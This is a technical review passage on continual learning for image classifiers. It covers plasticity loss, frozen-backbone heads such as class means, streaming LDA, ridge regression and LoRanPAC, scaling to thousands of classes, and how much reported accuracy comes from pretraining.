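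In the five main tests, AdaLin kept its plasticity and often outperformed the other methods. The deep linear network's training accuracy also held steady, but it was much lower. The sine and cosine units did poorly when class labels were reshuffled, so not every way of adding linearity reliably preserves plasticity. These tests trained whole networks, but the same units could be used in a multi-layer head on a frozen backbone, where the hidden layers face the same risk of losing plasticity.

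### A multi-layer head on a frozen ResNet-50

Elsayed and Mahmood tested such a head on a stream from mini-ImageNet, a set of 60,000 ImageNet images in 100 classes. The images arrive one at a time, in the strict streaming setup described earlier. Every 2,500 steps the experimenters reshuffle the labels, so all pictures labelled 17 might now be labelled 62. The stream lasts a million steps, or 400 tasks, and each picture appears about 17 times on average, usually with a different label.

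A frozen ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, supplies the features. The head has two hidden layers, with 300 and 150 ReLU units, and an output layer for the 100 classes. If it takes the usual 2,048 features as input, it has about 675,000 parameters, more than three times as many as a linear head.

Reshuffling the labels does not change which pictures belong together, so a learner could keep the head's hidden layers and relearn only the output layer, which assigns labels to the groups. If it overwrites the hidden layers after each reshuffle, it loses features it will need again. Freezing the backbone does not prevent this, because these features are in the head.

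Elsayed and Mahmood use two measures. The plasticity measure compares the loss on one example $Z$ before and after the update on it:

$$p(Z)=\max\!\left(1-\frac{L_{\text{after}}(Z)}{\max(L_{\text{before}}(Z),\epsilon)},\,0\right)$$

Suppose the head gives the correct label a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.61, and the update raises that probability to 5%, for a loss of 3.00. The update's score is then $p(Z)=1-3.00/4.61=0.35$. An update that reduces the loss to 0 scores 1, and one that does not help scores 0. Loss of plasticity is the average score in a window that starts halfway through the stream minus the average score in the last window.

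This measure detects when a head has stopped responding, but not whether its responses are useful. A rule that repeats the last label it received would score a perfect 1, because after each update it assigns that label a probability of 1.

Their forgetting measure is the online accuracy in the first window minus the online accuracy in the last. Unlike the forgetting score $F_T$, it does not involve testing the learner on old tasks. They reason that a learner should get better at each new reshuffle if it keeps its useful features, but not if it has to keep relearning them. Lost plasticity also lowers online accuracy, so this measure alone cannot distinguish it from forgetting.

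### Protecting the useful weights

Their training rule, UPGD, changes each weight $w$ by

$$w \leftarrow w-\alpha\,(g+\xi)\,(1-\bar U)$$

where $g$ is the gradient, $\xi$ is random noise and $\bar U$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how useful the weight is, judged by how much the loss would rise without it. Computing this rise exactly would require a separate pass through the network for every weight, so the experiments use the approximation $-g\,w$, averaged over recent steps. The rule divides this by the largest value in the network and passes the result through the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-x})$.

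A weight with $\bar U=1$ would not move and one with $\bar U=0$ would get the full update, but the sigmoid keeps the actual values closer together. The most useful weight has $\bar U=0.73$ and still gets 27% of the update, while a weight that makes no difference has $\bar U=0.5$ and gets 50%. Useful weights therefore change more slowly but are not locked, and the difference in update size can add up over many steps.

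Elsayed and Mahmood compared ten training methods on the same head and averaged the results over 20 runs. They tuned each method separately for the highest online accuracy over the whole stream. They publish the accuracies as curves, so the ranking is easier to read than the exact differences.

Methods that protect useful weights, including UPGD and a streaming version of elastic weight consolidation, performed best and kept improving as the labels changed. The streaming version of elastic weight consolidation pulls each weight towards its recent average, most strongly where past gradients were large. Shrink-and-perturb, which counters loss of plasticity but does not protect useful weights, had lower accuracy that held steady but did not improve.

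The ablation, which removed parts of UPGD one at a time, supports the same conclusion. On the streams with reshuffled labels, protecting useful weights produced the steady improvement, while neither the noise nor weight decay made a significant difference. The best setting on mini-ImageNet used no weight decay and very little noise.

The ranking of methods depends on the stream. When Elsayed and Mahmood rearranged the pixels of MNIST instead of the labels, old features became useless. On this stream, the streaming version of elastic weight consolidation kept losing accuracy, while shrink-and-perturb held steady. UPGD worked on both streams, which is its main advantage over methods that address only one of the problems.

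All ten methods trained the same multi-layer head. The experiment therefore shows that such a head can forget and lose plasticity even on fixed features, and that the training rule matters, but it does not show that a multi-layer head is necessary. The comparison did not include a linear head, which has no hidden features to lose, or a class-mean head, which has no trained weights. The backbone had been trained on ImageNet, the source of these 100 classes, so its features probably separate them well without further hidden layers.

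The subset test by Lesort and colleagues gives some reason to expect a linear head to do well. A linear head trained on about 20 examples per class came within seven points of its full-data accuracy on CORe50, and each task here supplies about 25. But a streaming head is trained on each example only once, and it starts from weights that fit the wrong labels.

### Why the number of classes matters

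After a random reshuffle of $K$ labels, each class keeps its old label with probability $1/K$. With more classes, this probability falls, and a task of fixed length has fewer examples of each class. Elsayed and Mahmood used three streams with different numbers of classes, all with 2,500 steps per task. One of them uses EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits.

| Stream | Classes | Chance of keeping the label | Examples per class in each task | What they trained |
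|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% | 250 | Small convolutional network |
| EMNIST | 47 | 2.1% | 53 | Fully connected network on pixels |
| mini-ImageNet | 100 | 1% | 25 | Head on frozen ResNet-50 |

Most methods showed no loss of plasticity on CIFAR-10, while most did on EMNIST. Elsayed and Mahmood had expected this because a label is more likely to stay the same after a reshuffle when there are only ten classes. That explanation seems incomplete. Going from 10 to 100 classes only raises the share of labels that change from 90% to 99%, but it cuts the number of examples per class by a factor of ten. The streams also use different networks and images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of classes.

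Fewer examples per class also lower the best achievable online accuracy. Even a learner that recognised all 100 groups perfectly and needed just one example to learn each group's new name would have to guess the first time it met each group after a reshuffle. It would get about 100 of the 2,500 predictions wrong, limiting its accuracy to roughly 96%. With ten classes, the limit would be 99.6%. Online accuracies from streams with different numbers of classes are therefore not directly comparable.

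### When labels change their meaning

A head built from totals does not lose plasticity the way a network does, because it can compute the average for the thousandth class as easily as for the first. Being able to add classes is all the head needs in an ordinary class-incremental stream, since a picture labeled "fox" keeps that label when a wolf class is added.

*On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* distinguishes input-distribution shift, where the images change, from concept shift, where the same images get new labels, as when labels are reshuffled. Something like concept shift can happen in practice, for instance when a shop reassigns its product codes.

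An order-independent head cannot handle such a change, however good its features are, because by definition it ends up the same whichever labels came last. Suppose it is trained on the same pictures twice, once with foxes labelled A and once with foxes labelled B. It then predicts the same label for a fox picture in either order, and that label is correct for at most one of the two orders.

A head that classifies by class means takes longer to adapt to new labels the longer the old ones were stable. Suppose foxes are labelled A and wolves B for ten months, and then the labels are swapped for good, with the same number of pictures of each animal every month. The average for A contains more fox than wolf for the next ten months, and until then the head gets typical pictures of both animals wrong. The gradient-trained linear head in the earlier example needed only 36 steps to undo 2,500 steps.

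Ridge regression fails in the same way. With ideal features, a ridge head trained on one task alone would score 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other. If each task contains the same mix of pictures, the total $G$ of feature products grows in proportion to the number of tasks. The total $C$, which links features to labels, sums the contributions from every task's labelling. If the penalty $\lambda$ is negligible, the head is then the plain average of the heads for the separate tasks.

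The head's score for each label on a fox picture is then the fraction of tasks in which foxes had that label. After two tasks with different labels, the old and new labels tie at one half. After 400 tasks with 100 labels, foxes have had each label about four times on average, and the head predicts the most frequent one, which has typically come up about ten times. This is the current label with a probability of about 10 in 400, or 2.5%, compared with 1% for guessing. Joint training of the same head on all 400 tasks would give the same result, so it is the wrong reference for a stream in which labels change between tasks.

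Streaming LDA has an additional problem because it measures how far pictures lie from the average for their label. Once that average mixes foxes and wolves, the difference between the two species counts as variation within a class, and the head learns to ignore the features that separate them.

The remedy is to discount old data. For ridge regression, each new example can update

$$C \leftarrow \gamma\,C + z\,y^\top$$

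with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. If only the labels change, $G$ can keep its full history because it contains no labels. Multiplying all of $C$ by the same factor does not change which label scores highest, as long as $\lambda$ is fixed.

A smaller $\gamma$ lets the head adapt faster to new labels but leaves it effectively fewer examples to learn from. With $\gamma=0.999$, past examples carry the same total weight as 1,000 fully weighted ones, or ten per class when there are 100 classes. Once the labels are reshuffled, the new ones take about 690 steps to outweigh the old ones, which is 28% of a 2,500-step task. With $\gamma=0.99$, this takes only 69 steps, but the head has the equivalent of only one example per class.

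Fading everything at the same rate also brings back forgetting. With $\gamma=0.999$, a class that does not appear for 5,000 steps keeps less than 1% of its weight, even if its label never changed. A class-mean head can avoid this by updating an average only when its own label appears:

$$\mu_k \leftarrow 0.9\,\mu_k + 0.1\,z$$

An animal's average then stays the same even if the animal is away for a year. If its label passes to another animal, seven examples of the new animal are enough to give it more than half the weight in the average. But this average is as noisy as a plain average of 19 pictures, even if the learner has seen thousands, so the discount throws away useful data on a stream whose labels never change.

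## Streams with hundreds or thousands of classes

Most of the experiments described so far used between 10 and 200 classes, but a system that recognises products, plants or landmarks may need thousands. Some papers apply the term "large-scale" to the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and others to the 1,000 of ImageNet. *A Good Start Matters* (2025) combines ImageNet with a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, for a total of 1,365 classes. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) extends ImageNet to 2,000 classes and also uses a stream of photographs of 10,788 landmarks.

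A stream can be large without having many classes. CLOC, in which the model predicts where a photograph was taken, has 39 million images but only 712 classes. An experimenter can also split the same ImageNet classes into 10 tasks or 500. More classes make classification harder, and more tasks give small errors more chances to build up.

### What grows with the number of classes

Every added class is another possible wrong answer. Suppose a fox picture's features have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being closer to the average of any given wrong class than to the fox average, and these chances are independent. A class-mean head then gets about 1% of fox pictures wrong with 100 classes, 9.5% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000.

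Real classes are not independent, so the effect of a new class depends on how closely it resembles the existing ones. A hundred new kinds of lorry would hardly affect how well a classifier recognises foxes, while one more species of fox might. The feature space has enough dimensions to keep thousands of classes well apart. Among 10,000 random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the closest pair would have a cosine of only about 0.12, but the averages of real classes lie much closer together than that.

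With more classes, each class also appears in fewer batches. A shuffled batch of 128 pictures leaves out about 28% of the classes if there are 100 equally common ones, and 88% if there are 1,000. When a head is trained by gradient descent, each update can damage its predictions for classes missing from the batch, and with more classes it takes longer for pictures that repair the damage to arrive. Heads built from totals don't need to see a class again, but they need enough pictures to estimate each class's average. The landmark stream has about 40 pictures per class, and CLOC has about 55,000.

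Memory depends on what the head stores. These are the sizes for ResNet-50's 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, at four bytes per number:

| What the learner stores | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | 1,000 × 2,048 | 8 MB |
| One shared covariance matrix | 2,048 × 2,048 | 17 MB |
| A covariance matrix per class | 1,000 × 2,048 × 2,048 | 17 GB |
| $G$ for a random layer of 10,000 units | 10,000 × 10,000 | 400 MB |
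| Every feature vector from ImageNet | 1.28 million × 2,048 | 10.5 GB |

The shared covariance matrix and $G$ stay the same size however many classes arrive. A ridge head also needs $C$, which grows with the number of classes. After the random layer, $C$ takes 40 MB for 1,000 classes and would take as much memory as $G$ for 10,000.

A separate covariance matrix for each class would let the head capture differences in how classes vary, such as foxes varying in colour and zebras in their stripes. Hayes and Kanan rejected the idea for ImageNet because the matrices would take too much memory. Estimating them would also require more data than most classes have, since each matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries and ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class.

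Jučas and Pan (2026), in *Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning*, compared a shared matrix with separate matrices on the features of a random network that had never trained on any image. On the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, the shared matrix, which makes the head smaller, gave 30.8% final accuracy, and separate matrices gave 21.9%. Separate matrices might do better on good pretrained features.

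### Streaming LDA on 1,000 ImageNet classes

Hayes and Kanan ran the best-known early test at this scale. They trained a ResNet-18 on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and then froze it. They then trained a streaming LDA classifier on its features in one pass through the dataset, one image at a time, starting with the same 100 classes and continuing with the 900 the backbone had never seen. After every 100 classes, they measured how often the correct class was among the classifier's five highest-scoring classes (top-5 accuracy), testing on all classes so far.

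As in their CORe50 test, the scores are relative to a network trained offline, whose final top-5 accuracy here was 89.08%.

| Method | What it trains after the first 100 classes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the stream | Last layer | 0.146 |
| ExStream | Last layer | 0.569 |
| Streaming LDA | Last layer | 0.752 |
| iCaRL | Whole network | 0.692 |
| End-to-End Incremental Learning | Whole network | 0.780 |
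| Offline training | Last layer | 0.853 |

ExStream replays up to 20 stored feature vectors per class. End-to-End Incremental Learning modifies iCaRL by predicting with the network's own output layer and varying its stored images more. Its average accuracy was higher than streaming LDA's, but streaming LDA was more accurate at the end of the stream. iCaRL and End-to-End had an easier task because they received 100 classes at a time and could go over them repeatedly.

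Streaming LDA used far less time and memory than both iCaRL and ExStream. It took 30 minutes, while ExStream took 31 hours and stored 41 MB of vectors. ResNet-18 has only 512 features, so streaming LDA's 1,000 class means take up just 2 MB on top of its covariance matrix.

Judging by the offline row, freezing the backbone after 100 classes accounts for about 0.15 of the loss, and streaming LDA for another 0.10. Little of that 0.10 can be forgetting, because streaming LDA's running totals retain what the early images contributed. More likely, one Gaussian shape shared by all 1,000 classes fits worse than a boundary trained directly to separate them. On CORe50, which has ten categories, the two heads performed about equally.

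How well an experiment tests learning of new classes depends on which classes the backbone has already been trained on. Many later experiments use a backbone trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so an ImageNet stream contains no new classes. In this experiment, 90% of the classes were new. In a further test, streaming LDA outperformed iCaRL with a backbone trained on only 50 classes, and also outperformed End-to-End with one trained on 75, although both of those methods had started from 100.

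The covariance matrix estimated from the first 100 classes also worked for the other 900. Keeping it fixed lowered the score only from 0.752 to 0.748, so pictures of the new classes must vary around their class averages in much the same way. But the first 100 classes were a random sample from the same collection, with animals, vehicles and tools mixed, which made this an easier test than a stream that began with 100 breeds of dog.

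### Many small tasks

Hayes and Kanan added 100 classes at a time. Jučas and Pan examined what happens as the tasks get smaller, with no pretraining and no stored pictures. Their system, CIRCLE, combines several streaming LDA heads on the features of fixed random networks. These are the final accuracies on CIFAR-100, in per cent:

| Method | When its features train | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks |
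|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFC++ | Throughout | 52.68 | 42.10 | 26.95 | 16.40 |
| DS-AL | On the first task | 41.76 | 34.89 | 25.84 | 15.02 |
| CIRCLE | Never | 45.34 | 45.34 | 45.35 | 45.34 |

EFC++ trains its backbone on every task and tries to correct the stored class statistics for the resulting drift. It is the best of the three with 10 tasks, but each correction is approximate and the errors accumulate. DS-AL has no drift after the first task, but that task shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and with 100 tasks it contains a single class. First-session adaptation therefore needs a large and varied first session, or a backbone that was already good.

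They also divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 500 tasks of two classes each. EFC++ got every test image from the first task wrong after about 30 tasks, and AdaGauss, a similar method, did so after about 75. EFC++ was so slow that they stopped it after nearly five days, and AdaGauss failed numerically after about 110 tasks. CIRCLE completed all 500 tasks with the highest accuracy at every stage, and its accuracy on the first task never fell to zero. These results are averages of only two runs.

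CIRCLE's accuracy is low by the standards of pretrained networks, but nothing in it changes with the number of tasks, so it is a useful baseline for isolating the effect of the task count on the other two designs.

### When the arithmetic breaks down

An order-free head is exact on paper, but a computer rounds every number. *LoRanPAC* reports what this does to a head with a random layer of 100,000 units, ten times RanPAC's usual size. The matrix $G$ can be written in terms of its eigenvectors $u_j$ and eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and the ridge solution becomes

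$$W = \sum_j \frac{1}{\mu_j+\lambda}\;u_ju_j^\top C$$

Each eigenvector is a direction in the space of random features, and its eigenvalue measures how much the pictures seen so far vary along that direction. With no penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the head leaves out directions whose eigenvalue is exactly zero.

In the experiment, the largest eigenvalues stayed near $10^{11}$, while the smallest suddenly dropped to about $10^{-5}$ after a certain number of tasks. These differ by a factor of $10^{16}$, and a number stored in eight bytes has only about 16 significant digits, so the smallest eigenvalues are hard to distinguish from rounding error. The formula divides by them, so a rounding error of 0.001 in $C$ along one of their eigenvectors becomes an error of 100 in the weights.

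At that point, the unpenalised head's training error rose sharply and its test accuracy fell sharply. The head had more random units than there were pictures, so it should have been able to fit the training data perfectly. The high training error therefore shows that the arithmetic had failed, rather than that the head had forgotten or lacked capacity.

A ridge penalty of $\lambda=10^4$ repairs this by reducing the same error of 0.001 to $10^{-7}$, and it hardly affects a direction with an eigenvalue of $10^{11}$. *LoRanPAC* instead drops the weakest directions. After each task it combines the directions it has kept with the new pictures' features, recomputes the singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues), and discards a fixed percentage of them, starting with the smallest. Without this last step accuracy was almost zero, and discarding 5% or more gave stable results.

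The learner cannot recover a direction it dropped earlier, so this head no longer gives exactly the same result for every task order. The paper proves a bound on the training error that depends on the largest eigenvalue dropped at each task, summed over all tasks. If each of 1,000 tasks drops nothing above $10^{-5}$, the sum is at most 0.01, which is negligible next to the eigenvalues that remain.

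RanPAC already has a penalty and does not fail in this way. Its weakness is that it chooses $\lambda$ using images held out from the newest task. When that task contains few classes, those images poorly represent all the classes the head has to recognise. The table shows final accuracies in per cent on the same frozen ViT-B/16, without first-session adaptation. StanfordCars contains 196 models of car.

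| Dataset | RanPAC, 5 classes per task | RanPAC, 10 per task | LoRanPAC, 5 per task | LoRanPAC, 10 per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.71 | 87.02 | 88.18 | 88.18 |
| ImageNet-A | 56.48 | 62.34 | 62.74 | 63.20 |
| StanfordCars | 58.03 | 71.40 | 74.21 | 74.39 |

With one class per task, all the held-out pictures show the same class, so they cannot be used to check whether a given $\lambda$ separates that class from the others. In this setting, RanPAC's final accuracy on two of the eight datasets averaged about 36%, with a standard deviation of 25 points across runs. LoRanPAC scored between 60.8% and 92.5% on the eight datasets, always within half a point of its results with larger tasks.

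The small, steady lead on CIFAR-100 probably comes partly from LoRanPAC's larger random layer. A sensible fixed $\lambda$ might have prevented the collapses. RanPAC can work well with a value such as $10^4$, but the right value depends on the scale of the features. *LoRanPAC* cites a system with random Fourier features that did better with about $10^{-5}$. A percentage of directions to drop is easier to set in advance than $\lambda$.

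LoRanPAC is also up to 1,000 times faster when both methods use 25,000 units, but it does not save much memory. After the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-100, dropping 5% leaves 47,500 directions of 100,000 numbers each, or 19 GB at four bytes per number. On a longer stream, memory use would level off at 38 GB, close to the 40 GB that $G$ would need. The tests cover hundreds of classes at most, so they show stability over many tasks but not over thousands of classes.

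### Storing every picture's features

A head can also store every feature vector and look up the most similar ones. *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* describes such a system, Adaptive Continual Memory. For each new picture, it finds the nearest stored vectors, predicts their most common label, and then stores the new vector with its correct label. The vectors already in memory do not change when new classes arrive.

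The argument for storing everything is that storage is cheap. Keeping the whole of CLOC cost about $83 at 2017 prices, while one training run of a standard replay method cost over $2,000. At 256 numbers per picture, a camera taking 30 pictures a second would fill about 900 GB a year. Retrieval is also fast, because an approximate index can search 30 million vectors with only a few hundred comparisons.

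The researchers claim that the system never forgets the label of a picture it has stored. This is strictly true only if the system uses a single nearest neighbour and the index finds that neighbour. If several neighbours vote, enough similar pictures with another label can change the answer.

They tested the system on CLOC and the landmark stream, both in upload order, with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. On the 10,788 landmarks, its online accuracy was 35 points higher than that of replay methods that train the whole network, and 10 points higher than that of the best other head on the same fixed features. On held-out pictures after the stream, it was about 20 points more accurate than both groups of methods.

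On CLOC, the other fixed-feature heads, including class means and streaming LDA, fell to chance accuracy, probably because each class is a region of the world and has no typical appearance. A region's pictures show beaches, meals and street signs, and their average resembles none of them. A method that stores individual pictures can recognise a particular beach without an average for the whole region.

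Repeated labels could explain part of these online scores, so the experimenters also measured near-future accuracy. The system still led the other fixed-feature heads by 5 to 10 points.

Before the stream began, the experimenters adapted the pretrained features by training a two-layer network on early data from the same source, which reduced ResNet-50's 2,048 features to 256. They then froze this network. Without it, online accuracy was over 30 points lower with ResNet-50 but only 5 points lower with XCiT-DINO, which outputs 512 features. They attribute ResNet-50's larger drop to its longer feature vectors, because distances become less informative in many dimensions. But the small network also learned from the stream's own labels, so the improvement could come from shorter vectors, better-adapted features, or both.

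A later result on CLOC shows that frozen features can support more than this. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) reports that a model with a frozen pretrained backbone reached almost double the previous best average online accuracy, on about 37 million of the pictures. Short-term repetitions were left in the stream, so part of the gain may come from exploiting them.

### Beyond 1,000 classes

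Prabhu and colleagues compared training the whole ResNet-50 on the landmark stream with training only its last layer, replaying stored pictures in both cases. Last-layer training got three times as many steps to equalise the computation, but still finished 23.7 points behind. With a stronger backbone, pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures before ImageNet, the gap was 9.5 points. Training only the last layer of this stronger backbone beat full training of the weaker one by 8.1 points on average.

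The number of classes is only part of the reason for these gaps, since landmarks also differ from the objects in ImageNet, and a trained linear layer is a different head from class means or ridge regression. Still, the comparison shows that the quality of the backbone can matter more than whether it is frozen.

*Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on adding a class among thousands. They stored DINOv2 feature vectors for 9,999 species of plants and animals, with 50 pictures each, then added the one remaining species a few pictures at a time. They repeated this with every species as the new one. Five to ten pictures substantially improved recognition of the new species. Before any of its pictures were added, the memory placed 35.2% of the new species' pictures in the right genus.

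Another test added 64 new classes to a memory of ImageNet's 1,000. Accuracy on the old classes changed by no more than 0.04 points, and accuracy on the new ones was about 87%. The new classes came from a dataset designed not to overlap with ImageNet, so few of them are likely to be confused with an old class. Adding classes that resemble the old ones, such as 64 more breeds of dog, could have reduced accuracy more.

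Neither experiment is a full stream, but the order in which classes arrive doesn't change the vectors this kind of memory stores. The 83.6% that Geirhos and colleagues report for all of ImageNet is therefore also the accuracy the memory would reach at the end of a 1,000-class stream. A linear probe on the same features scored 86.3%. For the same reason, older tests are also relevant, such as *Local Similarity-Aware Deep Feature Embedding* (2016), which trained features on 1,000 ImageNet classes and applied a class-mean classifier to 10,000.

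*CLARE* reports 66.88% after 100 tasks on OmniBenchmark-1k, more than double the score of an earlier method with trainable adapters. CLARE also keeps training its adapters, so this is not a result for fixed features. On ImageNet-R in 50 tasks, it beat Aper, which adapts on the first task and then uses class means, by 11.7 points. But better fixed heads gain almost as much over class means. In *LoRanPAC*'s tests on ImageNet-R, class means on frozen features scored 63.5% and LoRanPAC scored about 73.7%. The comparison with Aper therefore does little to show whether long streams need trained adapters.

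There is little evidence on the full ImageNet-21k collection, which has roughly 21,000 classes. Prabhu and colleagues included 1,000 of those classes in their 2,000-class stream, but they used the landmarks dataset to compare training the last layer with training the whole network. Class means and ridge heads give the same result whatever order the classes arrive in, so for these heads researchers could fill much of the gap by fitting all the classes at once instead of running a stream.

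## How much of the accuracy comes from pretraining

A class-mean classifier on a frozen backbone is unaffected by the order of the data, so its final score does not depend on any technique against forgetting. If class means score 83% on a stream and an elaborate method on the same backbone scores 84%, the method has added one percentage point. Several groups have run such comparisons, and together they show how much of a published accuracy comes from the continual-learning method.

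### A ladder of references

McDonnell and colleagues switched off the parts of RanPAC one at a time and also fine-tuned the whole network on all the data at once. The table gives final accuracy, in per cent, for four methods that start from a pretrained ViT-B/16. The first uses class means on the frozen features. The second applies RanPAC's random layer and ridge regression to the same features. The third uses the same head after adapting the backbone on the first task, and the fourth is joint fine-tuning. The last column divides the class-means accuracy by the joint fine-tuning accuracy.

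| Dataset | Class means | Better head | Adapted backbone | Joint fine-tuning | Class means / joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 93.6 | 89% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.2 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 86.6 | 71% |
| ImageNet-A | 49.3 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 71.0 | 69% |
| CUB | 86.7 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 91.1 | 95% |
| OmniBenchmark | 73.2 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 80.3 | 91% |
| VTAB | 88.4 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 92.5 | 96% |
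| Stanford Cars | 37.9 | 67.1 | 77.7 | 83.7 | 45% |

The gap between the simplest head and joint fine-tuning is only about ten points on CIFAR-100, so a score near 90% there is weak evidence for a method. On Stanford Cars, the gap is 46 points.

The pretraining data is a likelier reason for the low score on cars than fine distinctions alone. ImageNet-21K includes many bird species but hardly any individual car models. The 200 bird species in CUB are also hard to tell apart, yet class means reach 95% of the joint score there.

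Class means can score low even when the features contain the necessary information. On Stanford Cars, the better head got 67.1% from the same frozen features, or 80% of the joint score, and a linear probe trained on all the classes at once got 66.4%. The features separated many car models in a way that class means could not use. The accuracy of the best available head on frozen features is therefore a better measure of what a backbone already offers.

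None of these rungs shows how well a head would do without pretraining, because even class means learn from the stream's labels. The missing rung comes from Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues, in *RanDumb*. They turn the raw pixels of each picture into 25,000 random Fourier features, the kind that KLDA uses, and add a head much like streaming LDA. They also tested the same head on a pretrained ViT-B/16. Removing the decorrelation step leaves plain class means, so their results on CIFAR-100 fill a small grid:

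| Input to the head | Class means | With decorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 10.4 | 19.0 |
| Random features of the pixels | 12.0 | 28.6 |
| Pretrained ViT-B/16 features | 83.5 | 86.8 |

Guessing would give 1% accuracy. With the better head, replacing random features with pretrained ones adds 58 points, far more than any change of head. Part of this gain comes from the network's structure, which helps even when the weights are random. The untrained networks of Jučas and Pan reached 45% on CIFAR-100, so pretraining would account for about 41 points.

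### Why the steps do not add up

It is tempting to read the ladder as a budget: on Stanford Cars, 29.2 points from the head, 10.6 from adaptation and 6.0 that only joint fine-tuning achieves. The amounts depend on the order of the steps, however. McDonnell and colleagues also tried class means on the adapted backbone:

| Stanford Cars | Frozen backbone | Adapted backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | 37.9 | 41.4 |
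| Random layer and ridge | 67.1 | 77.7 |

Adaptation adds 3.5 points with class means but 10.6 with the better head. The better head adds 29.2 points before adaptation and 36.3 after it. The adapted features probably separate the car models more clearly, but in directions that class means still weight badly. The credit each change gets therefore depends on which is counted first, and neither order is more correct. Averaging the two orders would credit the head with about 33 points and adaptation with 7, but this split is a convention, since part of the gain comes from combining the two changes.

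On CIFAR-100, adaptation adds 4.4 points for class means and 3.2 for the better head, so the two improvements seem to overlap. Part of this difference in points arises because the better head leaves fewer errors to correct. Adaptation removes a similar share of errors in both cases, 27% for class means and 29% for the better head. On Stanford Cars, the difference remains on this measure too, at 6% for class means and 32% for the better head.

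Joint training can also mislead as a reference, because its accuracy depends on the particular training run. On VTAB, RanPAC scored 0.1 points higher than joint fine-tuning. Prabhu and colleagues report that their random features close 87% of the gap to joint training on CIFAR-100, scoring 28.6% against 33.0% for a jointly trained network that saw each image only once. Bayle and colleagues trained a convolutional network offline on the same dataset, also without pretraining, and it reached 74.27%. The random features reach 39% of that accuracy. A claim that a method reaches a certain share of joint performance needs to specify how the joint model was trained.

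### Removing the pretraining

The clearest way to see what pretraining contributes is to remove it and keep everything else fixed. Task-incremental streams suit this comparison because separate heads on a frozen backbone rule out forgetting. Galashov and colleagues compared backbones pretrained on ImageNet with a network that had no pretraining. Three of the pretrained backbones are the self-supervised ones described earlier. The last row gives the best results they found in earlier work.

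| Backbone | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | TinyImageNet, 10 tasks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 31.33 | 42.25 | 25.38 | 9.1 |
| Supervised | 69.34 | 78.1 | 74.68 | 85.8 |
| BYOL | 73.49 | 81.96 | 76.75 | 76.17 |
| ReLICv2 | 79.48 | 86.16 | 81.85 | 75.6 |
| SemPPL | 79.04 | 86.56 | 82.42 | 78.87 |
| Best earlier result | 63.3 | 73.70 | 48.17 | 66.10 |

On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, pretraining raises accuracy by 38 to 48 points. Every frozen backbone also beats the best earlier result on every stream. To the extent that the earlier methods started from untrained networks, this comparison measures the value of ImageNet and not the quality of those methods. Splitting CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks raises all the scores, because the learner then chooses among five classes instead of ten. (The paper gives the number of ImageNet tasks as 10 in one place and 60 in another,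 so the chance level for that column is uncertain.)

All these streams consist of everyday photographs. *Continual Learning with Bayesian Model based on a Fixed Pre-trained Feature Extractor* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2022) tested pretraining on medical images. Its head models each of ResNet-101's 2,048 features with a mixture of two Gaussians per class and treats the features as independent. The head's result also does not depend on the order of the classes.

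One study trained a backbone on pictures of 153 skin diseases, froze it, and used the other 40 diseases in the dataset as the continual-learning stream. A second stream came from a separate dataset of seven kinds of skin lesion, none among the 153. The score is mean class recall, the accuracy on each class averaged over the classes, which gives rare diseases the same weight as common ones.

| Backbone | 7 lesion classes | 40 disease classes |
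|---|---|---|
| Chance | 14.3 | 2.5 |
| Random weights | 21 | 6 |
| Trained on 153 other skin diseases | 58.4 | 63.1 |

Almost everything above chance came from the pretraining, even though it covered none of the diseases in the stream. When Yang and colleagues reduced the number of pretraining classes in steps from 153 to 10, recall generally fell. Fewer classes also meant fewer pictures, so the experiment does not show which mattered. The 6% understates what random weights can do in general, because this head ignores correlations between features. In the *RanDumb* grid above, accounting for them more than doubled the accuracy on random features.

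### Trained methods against simple heads

Comparing a continual-learning method with simpler baselines shows whether it improves on its own backbone. Janson and colleagues made this comparison for the prompt method L2P on four streams. One of them, 5-datasets, contains handwritten digits, house numbers, printed letters, clothing and the ten CIFAR-10 classes, one after another.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | CORe50 | 5-datasets | ImageNet-R |
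|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 83.70 | 83.23 | 79.84 | 55.56 |
| L2P | 83.83 | 78.33 | 81.14 | 61.57 |
| L2P with 50 stored pictures per class | 86.31 | 81.07 | 88.95 | – |

On CIFAR-100 the prompts make no noticeable difference, and on CORe50 L2P does worse than class means even with stored images. L2P does better on 5-datasets and ImageNet-R, where many images look less like ordinary photographs. This fits the idea that adapting the features helps when the data differ from the pretraining data.

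The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the prompts, because the heads differ too. L2P trains its head by gradient descent, which risks the forgetting described earlier. Its prompts might have improved the features while forgetting in the head offset some of the gain.

Scores copied from other papers add another uncertainty. McDonnell and colleagues list L2P at 72.5% on ImageNet-R, 11 points above the figure Janson and colleagues use. That gap is larger than L2P's six-point lead over class means. Even the higher figure is 0.7 points above the accuracy of RanPAC's head on frozen features.

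In late 2025, Bayle and colleagues made a similar comparison with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The competing method was DSDM, an associative memory that stores feature vectors and adds new entries as data arrives.

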